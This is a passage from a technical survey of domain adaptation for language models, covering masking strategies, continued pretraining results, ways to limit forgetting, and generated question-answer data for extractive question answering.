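With random masking, part of the training goes to words such as "by" and "the", which BERT can already fill in. *Effective Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adversarially Trained Language Models* (Vu, Phung and Haffari, 2020) compared four ways of choosing the 15% of tokens to mask. The task was to mark the names of entities in a text, which resembles extractive question answering in that the model selects spans, but there is no question. The labelled source was news, and the targets were tweets, financial filings and biomedical abstracts. Step 1 used an equal mixture of source and target text.

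- Random words, as in BERT.
- Content words, where nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns have a much higher chance of selection than prepositions or punctuation.
- Uncertain words, where the model's probabilities are most spread out. An exact measurement takes one pass through the network per token, so the team ran the model once on the unmasked sentence and used that as an estimate.
- Adversarially chosen words, which a second network picks to make BERT's loss as high as possible.

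The adversarial method solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{|M|=K}\;-\log P_\theta(x_M\mid x_{\setminus M}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for BERT's weights, $M$ for the set of hidden positions, $x_M$ for the words there, $x_{\setminus M}$ for the rest of the passage and $K$ for the number of words to hide. Checking every possible set is out of the question. A passage of 100 tokens with 15 hidden has about $2.5\times10^{17}$ of them. The second network instead gives each position $j$ a probability $\pi_j$ of selection, and the program samples sets of exactly $K$ positions. For this it needs the total weight $Z(j,k)$ of all ways to choose $k$ positions from $j$ to the end of the passage. It works backwards from the end:

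$$Z(j-1,k)=(1-\pi_{j-1})\,Z(j,k)+\pi_{j-1}\,Z(j,k-1).$$

Position $j-1$ either stays visible, which leaves $k$ positions to choose from the later ones, or joins the masked set, which leaves $k-1$. For the 100-token passage this takes about 1,500 steps. BERT then trains on the sampled set, and in about 30% of updates the second network also trains, with BERT's loss as its reward.

The adversarial method beat random masking by up to 1.64 F1 points on the six tasks and by up to 2.23 points in token-label accuracy. These gains are modest compared with the differences between text sources in the table above. The effect on question answering could be smaller or larger.

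Vu and colleagues argued that training should concentrate on words that are new in the target domain or change their meaning there. Masking a list of domain keywords, such as "warfarin" in medical text, would do this more directly, because the adversarial network masks such words only when BERT finds them hard to predict. No model could learn to predict some hard words, such as the number of patients in a trial, and training on those is probably wasted.

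### Choosing text for large language models

GPT-family models predict every next word, so there is no need to choose which words to hide. The main remaining decision is which text to use, and the amount varies widely. Tsunokake and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on JP1 manuals totalling only 18.3 million tokens. They added about nine times as much general Japanese text, by file size, and made three training passes.

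To adapt a model to a whole domain, teams now extract text from web crawls. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, did this for German medical text. They sampled about 260,000 pages from the German part of FineWeb2, a cleaned web crawl, and had a large model label each page as medical or not. Three people checked 100 of these labels and found an F1 of about 91. The team then trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it on all 427.7 million German pages, keeping 7.3 million pages, or 5.1 billion words. In tests, about 95% of the pages the classifier kept were medical, but it missed a fifth of the medical pages. A control run on unfiltered text suggested that the filtering helped.

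*CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added a quality filter and a topic map for Chinese web text. Three large models scored a sample of documents for qualities such as factual accuracy and causal reasoning, and the team trained a small model to imitate their scores. About a fifth of 73 million documents passed the filter. Removing weak sentences left 24.1 billion tokens, sorted into 403 topics. Topics are neighbours if they share typical keywords. To adapt a model to finance, the team trained it on documents from the finance topic that would not go out of date quickly, and in a second run added the ten nearest topics.

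A quality score may not predict how useful a text is. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) turned Korean conference talks on medicine and finance into question-answer pairs, with two optional stages that cleaned the transcripts and filtered the pairs. Using both stages raised the average rating from six experts from 3.36 to 3.58 out of 5. However, models that looked up answers in the cleaned corpus were no more accurate (74.8%) than models that used the original (76.7%). The study tested lookup, not pretraining, but its results are a reason to check how a filter affects the accuracy of answers.

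### Question-answering results from 2026

The finance benchmark covers six skills, including financial knowledge, calculation and compliance. The German score averages four medical exams. The Italian results come from *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), in which Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues trained six models of one to two billion parameters on 406 million words, almost a third of them from the records of a hospital emergency department. Their question-answering score averages results on the same medical exam questions asked with and without relevant text, so it is partly a reading test. They fine-tuned every model on labelled Italian tasks, including 434 exam questions, and the table compares fine-tuning with and without continued pretraining first.

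| Domain and study | Model | Without extra text | With extra text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese finance (Gan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 22.8 | +3.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | +0.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4 | 50.8 | +11.4 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 13.9 | 29.5 | +15.6 |
| German medicine (Doll and colleagues) | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 49.7 | 56.3 | +6.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 59.1 | 64.9 | +5.8 |
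| | Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 71.9 | 73.5 | +1.6 |
| Italian medicine (Ferrazzi and colleagues) | Gemma-3-1B, base | 52.4 | 19.2 | −33.2 |
| | Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 51.6 | 61.8 | +10.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B, base | 57.6 | 37.6 | −20.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 59.2 | 43.2 | −16.0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, base | 60.8 | 52.8 | −8.0 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, instruction-tuned | 64.0 | 57.6 | −6.4 |

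Continued pretraining raised every finance and German score but lowered five of the six Italian ones. Scores are comparable only within a row because the exams differ. The Italian team's comparison model, Qwen3-32B, scored 82.8, well above all the small models, with four worked examples in its prompt and no further training.

Some of the finance gain may come from learning the question format rather than finance. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.0 on the benchmark's knowledge questions, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 57.3. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to have so much less knowledge, so the 7B model's low score may reflect trouble with the format. Its score doubled to 76.0 after training. The 3B model's calculation score fell from 45.4 to 33.1 after training, and to 26.6 when the neighbouring topics were added. Adding those topics raised every model's overall average by another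 0.7 to 2.4 points, but it also increased the amount of text, so the extra tokens could be responsible.

Shin and Kim (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two families of models on question-answer pairs with machine-written questions. Accuracy fell by 1.93 points on domain benchmarks and by 0.98 points on a general knowledge test. They say they did not test continued pretraining, so the result is a reason for caution about fine-tuning on machine-written questions, not evidence against continued pretraining.

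### What separates the gains from the losses

The amount of text matters, though it cannot account for the Italian losses. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the same German medical text, 9.5 billion tokens in all, and tested each one at 18 points along the way. They fitted each model's accuracy after $x$ tokens with the curve

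$$y(x)=y_0+(A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right),$$

which starts at $y_0$, levels off at $A$ and reaches 90% of its total rise after $\tau\ln 10$ tokens. For medical multiple-choice questions, the median model reached that point after 3.5 billion tokens. This makes $\tau$ about 1.5 billion, so the first billion tokens bring roughly half the gain. If Italian needs about as many tokens per word as German, the 406 million Italian words come to some 750 million tokens, enough for about two-fifths of the gain on this curve. A short corpus should therefore produce a small improvement, but the Italian models lost up to 33 points.

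The researchers left two of the eight models out of the median curve because their accuracy barely changed compared with the noise between test points.

How good the answers sound is a poor guide to when to stop pretraining. A judge model compared each adapted model's free-text answers with those of the original. Its preference for the adapted model reached 90% of its total rise after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, half as many as accuracy needed to reach 90% of its own. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while factual correctness kept improving to the end. Preference levelled off sooner than accuracy in five of the six models that allowed the comparison ($p=0.06$), so the tendency is likely, but the twofold difference is not a precise estimate.

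The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is a more plausible cause of the Italian losses. Ferrazzi and colleagues used a peak rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, ten times the rate in the study of eight Qwen models and twenty times the rate that Tsunokake and colleagues used. Ferrazzi and colleagues also tried $5\times10^{-5}$, to reduce overfitting, but chose the higher rate because it gave the lowest word-prediction loss. Several experiments in the previous section showed that loss on domain text doesn't reliably predict question-answering performance, so a lower rate might have given better answers. The studies also differ in language, text and model, so this explanation is unproven.

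Recent models may also be easier to damage than older ones. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive to any change in its weights as pretraining goes on. Large weight updates during continued pretraining would therefore be riskier for such a model. Developers now pretrain even small models on trillions of tokens.

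Continued pretraining can make a model worse if the original pretraining already covered the domain well. Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, found that additional pretraining sometimes degrades a model, and more so when the new text is similar to the original data. RoBERTa's result on news is consistent with this, since its loss rose after 6.7 billion more tokens of a kind of text already covered in its original pretraining. The first of the two German papers cites Öncel's study for the opposite claim, that dissimilar text does the harm.

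The German medical pages came from a public web crawl, so Qwen and Mistral may well have trained on some of them. But German medicine would still have been a tiny share of their data, which leaves room to improve. The language of the new text also matters. BioMistral, a Mistral model further trained on mostly English biomedical papers, averaged 43.6 on the German exams, while a general-purpose Mistral model averaged 49.7.

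Continued pretraining helps less when the model is already strong or the task is easy. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model improved by 1.6 points, about the size of the standard error on its score, while the 7-billion-parameter models improved by about 6. The same pattern appears in encoders. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) applies continued pretraining on climate text to a newer BERT-type model. Scores rose by 6.3 points on judging sentiment and 4.2 on judging how specific a statement is, but by only 1.2 and 0.5 on two tasks where the original model already did well. The largest gains were on tasks that depend on a text's style, which a model would learn from training on more text of that kind.

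For large models, results also depend on whether training starts from the base or the instruction-tuned version. In the Italian experiment, the two versions of each model scored within about 3 points of each other on questions after fine-tuning alone. After continued pretraining, the instruction-tuned versions were ahead by 5 to 6 points for Llama and Qwen and by 43 for Gemma. *StatLLaMA* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) reports a similar split in teaching statistics to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training sequences that began with the base model failed to produce useful statistical reasoning, even when instruction tuning came later, while the instruction-tuned model adapted well. These sequences had several stages, so continued pretraining may not have caused the difference.

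Earlier studies disagree on whether instruction tuning should come before or after adaptation. One drawback of starting from an instruction-tuned model is that raw web pages give it no practice in following instructions. The German models lost some of that ability during continued pretraining, and Doll and colleagues recovered part of it by merging each adapted model with its original version.

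## Training on both domains at once, and other ways to prevent forgetting

A model trained in two stages may forget in the second what it learned in the first. It may lose the language of the target domain if the source questions come last, or the ability to find answer spans if the target text comes last. Multi-task training avoids having to choose an order by alternating between the two kinds of data, so the model never goes long without training on either.

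### The alternating schedule

Nishida and colleagues built their multi-task model from the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers. Both tasks share the lowest nine. The model has two copies of the top three, one for answering questions and one for predicting words, and both start with BERT's pretrained weights. The start and end vectors sit on top of the question-answering copy, and a word-prediction layer on top of the other.

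Training repeats the first two of these steps until the schedule ends:

1. Take 32 source questions with their passages. Run them through the nine shared layers and the question-answering copy, compute the span loss, and update all the weights involved.
2. On every tenth round, also take 32 target passages with some words hidden. Run them through the shared layers and the word-prediction copy, compute the loss on the hidden words, and update those weights.
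3. After the last round, discard the word-prediction copy and its output layer.

The finished model therefore has the same size and speed as an ordinary BERT question-answering model. Training takes about 10% more steps and needs memory for three extra layers.

Nishida's team based the split between shared and copied layers on earlier evidence that BERT's lower layers capture basic grammar, such as parts of speech, while its higher layers capture meaning, such as which words refer to the same thing. They reasoned that both tasks need the grammar of a text but use its meaning differently. Target text can improve the answers only through the nine shared layers, because the word-prediction copy is discarded. The team copied three layers in every experiment, so the results don't show how much the copying helps.

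The researchers also changed the input format. BERT's original pretraining gives the network two labelled segments of text and trains it to judge whether the second follows the first. Question answering uses the same two segments for the question and the passage. If target text also filled both segments, the model would practise a relation between them that is unrelated to matching a question to a passage. The researchers therefore entered each target passage as a single segment, with a special marker identifying it as plain text, and trained the model only to predict hidden words.

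The number of source questions determines how much target text the model reads. SQuAD has 87,599 training examples, so three passes cover 262,797. The model reads one target passage for every ten source examples, or about 26,280 passages, less than half of the 55,148 that the team collected from PubMed. Reading more would require a higher share of text steps, which might not help. In some pilot runs, one text step per hundred question steps worked better, and that ratio would cut the total to about 2,600 passages.

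### Alternating compared with one stage after the other

If fine-tuning on source questions makes a model forget much of the target domain's language, the multi-task model should clearly outperform the sequential one, which trains on all its target text before the source questions. Nishida's team compared the two on six pairs of datasets.

| Source → target | Sequential (EM/F1) | Multi-task (EM/F1) |
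|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → BioASQ | 44.5/57.1 | 45.4/57.8 |
| SQuAD → NewsQA | 35.2/51.0 | 35.9/51.4 |
| SQuAD → DuoRC | 25.4/33.8 | 25.5/34.1 |
| NewsQA → SQuAD | 59.7/75.3 | 60.6/75.8 |
| NewsQA → BioASQ | 36.6/50.4 | 36.8/50.3 |
| NewsQA → DuoRC | 23.7/32.7 | 23.8/32.3 |

The multi-task model has higher exact match in all six pairs, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, but higher F1 in only four. The largest gap on BioASQ, 0.9 points, is about 14 of 1,504 questions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two models. Forgetting during source fine-tuning was therefore small, or it affected knowledge that the test questions did not need.

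The comparison doesn't isolate forgetting either. The sequential model trained on pairs of text segments, with longer inputs and a separate schedule for reading the target text, and any of these differences could explain a gap of half a point. The multi-task model does have the practical advantage that it can train on the web pages of Natural Questions. The researchers could not train the sequential model on them, because judging whether one segment follows another makes little sense in pages full of list and table tags.

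Later work on generative models gives another reason to doubt that forgetting explains much here. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) tested ways to teach a model new documents so that it could answer questions about them. The usual method trains on the documents and then on question-answer pairs. Mixing the documents into the question stage, to stop the model from forgetting them, did not help. Performance improved when the model trained on questions before the documents, although Nishida's team had warned against this order. A generative model writes its answers with the same layer that predicts words, so it has no separate answer layer that later training would fail to update.

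### A single weighted loss

Alternating steps are one way to combine the two tasks, and adding their losses together is another. Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, first trained BERT on target text, as in the sequential recipe, and then fine-tuned it with the loss

$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{task}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{words}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{n}{n+m},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on $n$ labelled source examples and $L_{\text{words}}$ the loss on hidden words in $m$ target examples. Each batch held 4 source and 32 target examples, so $\lambda$ was 1/9. With an invented task loss of 0.3 and word loss of 2.4, the total is 0.03 + 2.13, and nearly all of it comes from word prediction. Nishida's schedule goes the other way, with ten source examples for each target passage.

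Karouzos and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The four product types (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances) give 12 source-target pairs. Accuracy averaged 89.93% for BERT fine-tuned on the source alone, 90.78% with further training on target text and 91.74% with the combined loss. The combined loss beat the sequential method in 11 of the 12 pairs, and its results varied less over five runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.38 against 0.67. This is better evidence for training on both at once than Nishida's comparison. But predicting hidden words in reviews partly trains a model to judge sentiment, as Uppaal's team argued, and Karouzos and colleagues left question answering to future work.

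The combined loss also helps teams without target labels decide when to stop training. Karouzos and colleagues held back some source reviews and some target text, and stopped when the combined loss on them was lowest. This gave 91.74%, compared with 91.30% for stopping at the lowest source loss, which ended training too early. However, training for ten passes gave 91.75%, so the main lesson may be to avoid stopping early. Neither loss-based rule uses target labels, unlike the rule Wang and colleagues used.

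### Forgetting how to follow instructions

Developers now usually start from an instruction-tuned model, so the skill at risk is broader and includes understanding a request, using the requested format and stopping when the answer is complete.

In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of instruction-following ability in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after training it on up to a billion tokens of news articles published after December 2023. The table gives scores on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. A response counts only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

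| News text read | Instruction-tuned model trained directly | Base model trained, then instruction tuning added back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | – |
| 100 million tokens | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| 500 million tokens | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| 1 billion tokens | 22.6 | 37.5 |

For the last column, they trained the base model, which had received no instruction tuning, and then added the difference between the two published versions:

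$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}^{\text{news}}+(\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Each $\theta$ is a model's full set of weights. The calculation takes one subtraction and one addition per weight and needs no instruction data. Rearranging the terms gives $\theta_{\text{instruct}}+(\theta_{\text{base}}^{\text{news}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$, so adding the instruction tuning back is the same as training the base model on news and adding the resulting weight change to the instruction-tuned model.

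The repair is incomplete. On grade-school mathematics problems, direct training lowered the model's score from 75.1% to 68.0%, while the repaired model scored 73.2%. Under a stricter rule for matching the final answer, the repaired model scored only 49.5%, against 55.4% for direct training and 75.0% for the original. An organisation that needs answers in a fixed format should test whether the repaired model still produces them. The method also requires the base model, which some developers don't release.

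In question answering from documents, the best evidence for moving a change learned on the base model comes from Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*. Their target text was about 17,000 Portuguese reports on oil-well drilling, full of abbreviations and technical terms, and the test questions came with the relevant extract from a report. They trained a LoRA correction on the reports and then added it to the instruction-tuned model at reduced strength:

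$$W'=W_{\text{instruct}}+c\,\Delta W,\qquad 0<c\le 1.$$

Corrections learned on the base model scored higher than those learned directly on the instruction-tuned model at every checkpoint, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Applying the corrections at full strength was too much for either model. The scores below are BERTScore F1, which compares answers by the similarity of their word vectors, so paraphrases can score well.

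| Model | Full strength ($c=1$) | Best strength | Trained on labelled questions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8 | 71.9 ($c=0.3$) | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 68.5 ($c=0.4$) | 75.5 |

At full strength, Qwen scored about the same as before training on the reports, and Llama scored worse. The reports therefore raised Qwen's score by about 3 points, a little under half the gain from labelled questions. Full strength mainly reduced precision, while recall stayed above the unadapted model's. This would happen if the answers contained the right content plus unrequested material.

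Guerra and colleagues chose both the length of training and the strength by scores on the test questions, so the gains are somewhat inflated. A team without labelled target questions couldn't choose this way, but guessing a strength of 0.3 or 0.4 would have worked for both models, since Qwen's score hardly changed between 0.3 and 0.8. BERTScore also cannot detect a wrong number in an otherwise similar answer, which matters in a drilling report.

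### Mixing in general text

Developers can try to prevent forgetting during training instead of repairing the model afterwards. According to the theory in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a model trained to convergence on new text without such measures ends up reflecting only that text. It learns the new facts quickly, because pretraining has already moved its weights away from their small starting values, and loses the old ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found milder effects in practice, with low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on specialised domains and slightly less in larger models. Real training usually stops well short of convergence, which may explain part of the difference.

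The most common way to counter forgetting is to mix general text into the target text, which researchers call replay or rehearsal. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as simple, widely used and often effective. Replay may also help the model learn the target text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments by Kotha and Liang in which replay made training on target data up to 2.06 times as data-efficient. But in the paper's own experiments, replay during continued pretraining was no substitute for including the domain's text from early in pretraining.

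Replay can also fail badly. In *MoL for LLMs*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on roughly equal amounts of medical material and general material (here, worked solutions to reasoning problems). One version used ordinary next-word prediction on everything. The other used next-word prediction only on the medical material, and on the general material it was penalised for departing from the original model's predictions.

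| Test | Unchanged model | Next-word prediction on everything | Penalty on general material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 74.9 | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.6 | 57.7 | 75.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500, no reasoning mode) | 85.4 | 66.0 | 84.4 |

Both versions learned the medical material equally well, but the one trained with ordinary replay lost 15 points on general knowledge and 19 on mathematics. The medical material included MedQA's own training questions, so the first row doesn't measure adaptation from unlabelled text. In a test closer to that setting, the same team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the penalty on 330 million tokens of internal documents from ZTE, a telecommunications company, and a similar amount of general text. Accuracy on simple questions about the company's domain rose from 48.7 to 57.7, and the general-knowledge score barely changed.

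### Keeping the model's predictions in place

The penalty in these experiments is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $h$ the text so far, it is

$$\text{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_w p_0(w\mid h)\,\ln\frac{p_0(w\mid h)}{p_\theta(w\mid h)},$$

with the sum over all possible next words $w$. Chen and colleagues used the reverse form, with the two distributions swapped.

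Ordinary replay trains the model to predict the replayed text, while the KL penalty only keeps its predictions close to the original model's. Suppose, as an invented example, that after some general text the original model gives "clots" a probability of 0.7 and "bleeding" 0.3, and that the next word is in fact "bleeding". Before medical training, next-word prediction gives a loss of $-\ln 0.3=1.20$ and pushes the probability of "bleeding" towards 1, although the model has not forgotten anything. The KL divergence is zero, so the penalty does not change the model. If medical training later shifts the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence rises to 0.18 and the penalty pulls them back towards 0.7 and 0.3.

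Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this difference. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they replayed text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-word prediction on that text caused more forgetting than no replay, while a KL penalty on the same text prevented almost all the forgetting. They then replaced the outside text with passages that the model wrote when given only the marker that opens a document. These passages resembled pretraining data, and included the title of a clinical trial, a piece on Cinderella and some code. A KL penalty on them worked as well as one on real text.

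A penalty can achieve less when the model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and found that it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish without getting worse at English. Springer and colleagues likewise found that longer pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune. Small models pretrained on very large corpora are therefore poor candidates for adaptation, even though they take the least compute to train.

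The text to which developers apply the penalty matters more than the penalty's exact form. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026, *InstructReplay*) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on questions and answers about recent facts. They applied a KL penalty on different kinds of text and measured the average decline on five general tests.

| Text under the KL penalty | Average decline (points) | Gain on new facts (points) |
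|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The answers to the new questions | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Unprompted samples from the model | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | 2.4 | 15.5 |

A KL penalty acts directly only on the contexts that developers supply, and affects others only through shared weights. In the last row, the supplied contexts are those in which people use an assistant. The source of the replayed answers also mattered. When the team trained on sampled words instead of full distributions, the decline was 3.1 points with the models' own answers and 7.5 points with the answers that came with the instruction dataset.

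*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a reverse KL penalty did not reliably prevent forgetting when Qwen3-8B learned financial and scientific questions. A weak penalty changed little, and a strong one could reduce learning without restoring the lost ability. The penalty covered only responses to the new task, which was also the least effective placement in the table above. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the original model on the new task reliably predicts how much a model forgets. The two results are compatible, because penalising a quantity that predicts forgetting may not prevent it.

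These experiments overstate the problem for extractive question answering in one respect. Much of the damage that Shi and colleagues measured came from answers becoming shorter. The median response to an IFEval prompt fell from 190 words to 20 because the training answers averaged about 30 tokens. Extractive question answering needs short answers, such as "gravity", so the same change could leave exact match unharmed or even improve it. The team also trained on question-answer pairs, and training on raw documents could affect a model differently.

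### Freezing and adding layers

Limiting which weights can change is another way to reduce forgetting, but the evidence on LoRA is mixed. In Shi's experiments, LoRA cut the average decline from 28.1 to 13.7 points, but the models gained only 5.1 points on the new facts instead of 15.2. When Marek's team used LoRA to adapt a small model from general web text to mathematics, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning. LoRA restricts the update to a low-rank form but doesn't restrict its effect on general text, and the training loss doesn't measure that effect.

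Developers can also add new weights to a model and train only those on the target text. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed one layer at a time and measured how much the loss on general text rose. Layers near the input mattered most, and importance fell towards the output. They duplicated the least important layers and set the output weights of each duplicate to zero, so that the enlarged model initially gave the same predictions as the original. They then trained only the duplicates on target text.

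Within the duplicates, the learning rate of each component depends on its importance for general text, $I$, on a scale where higher values mean more important:

$$\text{lr}=2\,(1-I)\,\text{lr}_{\text{base}}.$$

A component with an importance of 0.2 trains at 1.6 times the base learning rate, and one with an importance of 0.9 trains at a fifth of the base rate. The importance scores can change during training, so the method recomputes them periodically.

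The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B after training on medical text. MMLU tests general knowledge and MedQA medical knowledge.

| Method | MMLU | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 76.9 | 66.3 |
| All weights trained | 74.1 | 67.2 |
| All weights trained, general text mixed in | 74.5 | 68.9 |
| LoRA | 76.6 | 67.0 |
| New layers at even intervals, old ones frozen | 76.6 | 66.8 |
| ADEPT | 76.8 | 69.2 |

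ADEPT kept almost all of the general score and had the best medical score, while training about 15% of the parameters. Mixing in general text recovered less than half a point of the 2.9 points lost on MMLU, but it came within 0.4 points of ADEPT on medicine. The comparison on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, is less trustworthy because the five LoRA scores are identical to those for ADEPT without its added layers. These are different methods, so one set is probably a copying error. All the medical tests are multiple-choice exams, and a benefit in recalling medical facts may not carry over to reading a supplied abstract.

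ADEPT and Nishida's model both copy layers, but ADEPT keeps the copies because they hold what the model learned from the target text. Nishida's model discards its word-prediction copy and relies on target text to change the lower layers, including those that ADEPT protects. Changing these layers may be harmless in a 110-million-parameter model that does only one task, but it is riskier in a general assistant, whose other abilities depend on them.

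### Turning passages into instructions and responses

Most of these remedies need something extra, such as the base model, a supply of general text or a second copy of the network to compare against during training. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, worked with only an instruction-tuned model and the target passages. They rewrote the passages as requests with responses, so that the model would learn the material in the format its instruction tuning had used. A program splits each passage into sentences and parses their grammar, and then builds one of three exercises. For an invented sentence, "The committee approved the budget", they would look like this:

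- Masked word: the request asks the model to complete the sentence with "approved" hidden, and the response is "approved".
- Masked phrase: the hidden part is a grammatical unit, such as "the budget".
- Facts and sentences: the request asks for the facts in the sentence, and the response is the triple (committee, approved, budget). A second exercise asks for the sentence given the triple.

As in ordinary instruction tuning, the training loss covers only the response. The team tested two small models on RepliQA (about 18,000 questions on 3,000 news-style documents) and SciQAG (500 questions on 50 scientific papers). The models read all the test documents before any questions arrived, as a company's assistant could read a new manual. Scores are ROUGE-L F1, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed.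 The table gives results on RepliQA.

| Training on the passages | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Plain next-word prediction | 0.2 | 37.2 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
| Masked word | 35.5 | 28.1 | 31.7 | 31.9 |
| Masked phrase | 35.6 | 38.6 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| Facts and sentences | 36.8 | 34.3 | 29.4 | 29.5 |

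Plain next-word training on all of Llama's weights destroyed its ability to answer, while the three instruction-style exercises raised its score by 0.8 to 2.1 points. But the same training left Qwen's score unchanged, and on the scientific papers it barely changed Llama's (39.4, against 39.5 without training). The news-style documents contain over 20 times as many sentences as the papers, so perhaps the larger amount of training caused the collapse.

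LoRA prevented the collapse without any change of format. Llama with LoRA and plain next-word prediction scored 37.2, higher than any of the instruction-style exercises with all weights trained. Zhang and colleagues report that an instruction-style exercise beat plain training in 19 of 24 comparisons. All five exceptions were among the six comparisons that used Llama with LoRA, where only the masked-phrase exercise on RepliQA beat plain training. With Qwen, the instruction-style exercises beat plain training in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

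Each score comes from a single run, and some of the differences look like noise. With LoRA, Llama scored 38.6 after filling in phrases and 28.1 after filling in single words, a gap that is hard to explain between such similar exercises. The team also tuned the learning rate and chose the number of passes separately for each case, based on the training loss. Differences of one or two points between exercises are therefore unreliable, but the fall to 0.2 is far too large to be chance.

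Zhang's team used models with at most 3 billion parameters and left open whether larger ones would behave the same way. They also did not compare the exercises with a KL penalty on the model's own answers, which needs a set of general prompts but no base model or other outside text.

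## Generated questions, model-guessed answers and aligned representations

Word prediction trains a model on the language of target passages, but not on finding answers in them. In the factorisation $p(c)\,p(q\mid c)\,p(a\mid c,q)$, word prediction covers only $p(c)$. The start and end vectors still learn entirely from Wikipedia questions, so training includes no examples of how a question about a drug trial relates to the abstract that answers it.

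Researchers have tried to supply that practice by generating questions about target passages, or by training the model on its own guessed answers to real target questions. Others train the network to give source and target inputs similar internal vectors, so that an answer layer trained on one domain can also work on the other.

### Writing questions for target passages

Around 2019, generating a question-answer pair usually took three networks. One picked a span that looked like an answer, another wrote a question for it, and a third answered that question from the passage. A check called round-trip filtering discarded the pair if the third network returned a different span. An early mistake in such a pipeline affects the later steps. For example, a span with the wrong boundaries leads to an odd question.

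Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, replaced the three networks with one. They took BART, a pretrained model that reads a passage in both directions and writes its output word by word, and fine-tuned it on SQuAD with the loss $-\log p(a,q\mid c)$. Their best version, QAGen2S, works on target passages as follows:

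1. Generate a question from the passage.
2. Attach the question to the passage, run the same network again and generate the answer.
3. Discard the pair if the answer does not occur word for word in the passage, which happened to 10 to 15% of samples.
4. Produce ten pairs per passage this way, and keep the five with the highest likelihood score.
5. Train a BERT reader on the pairs that remain, with or without SQuAD's own questions.

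The likelihood score is the sum $\sum_i \log p(a_i\mid c,q)$ over the tokens of the answer. It leaves out the question's tokens because questions are longer and would dominate the total. The sum slightly favours short answers. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would score −0.33, while a four-token answer with every token at 0.9 would score −0.42. Averaging over the tokens would remove that preference, but it worked slightly worse.

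The team generated questions by randomly sampling from the most likely next words. Beam search, which looks for the most probable output, produced many small variations on the same question. A reader trained only on beam-search questions scored 63.2 F1 on Natural Questions, and one trained on sampled questions scored 66.2.

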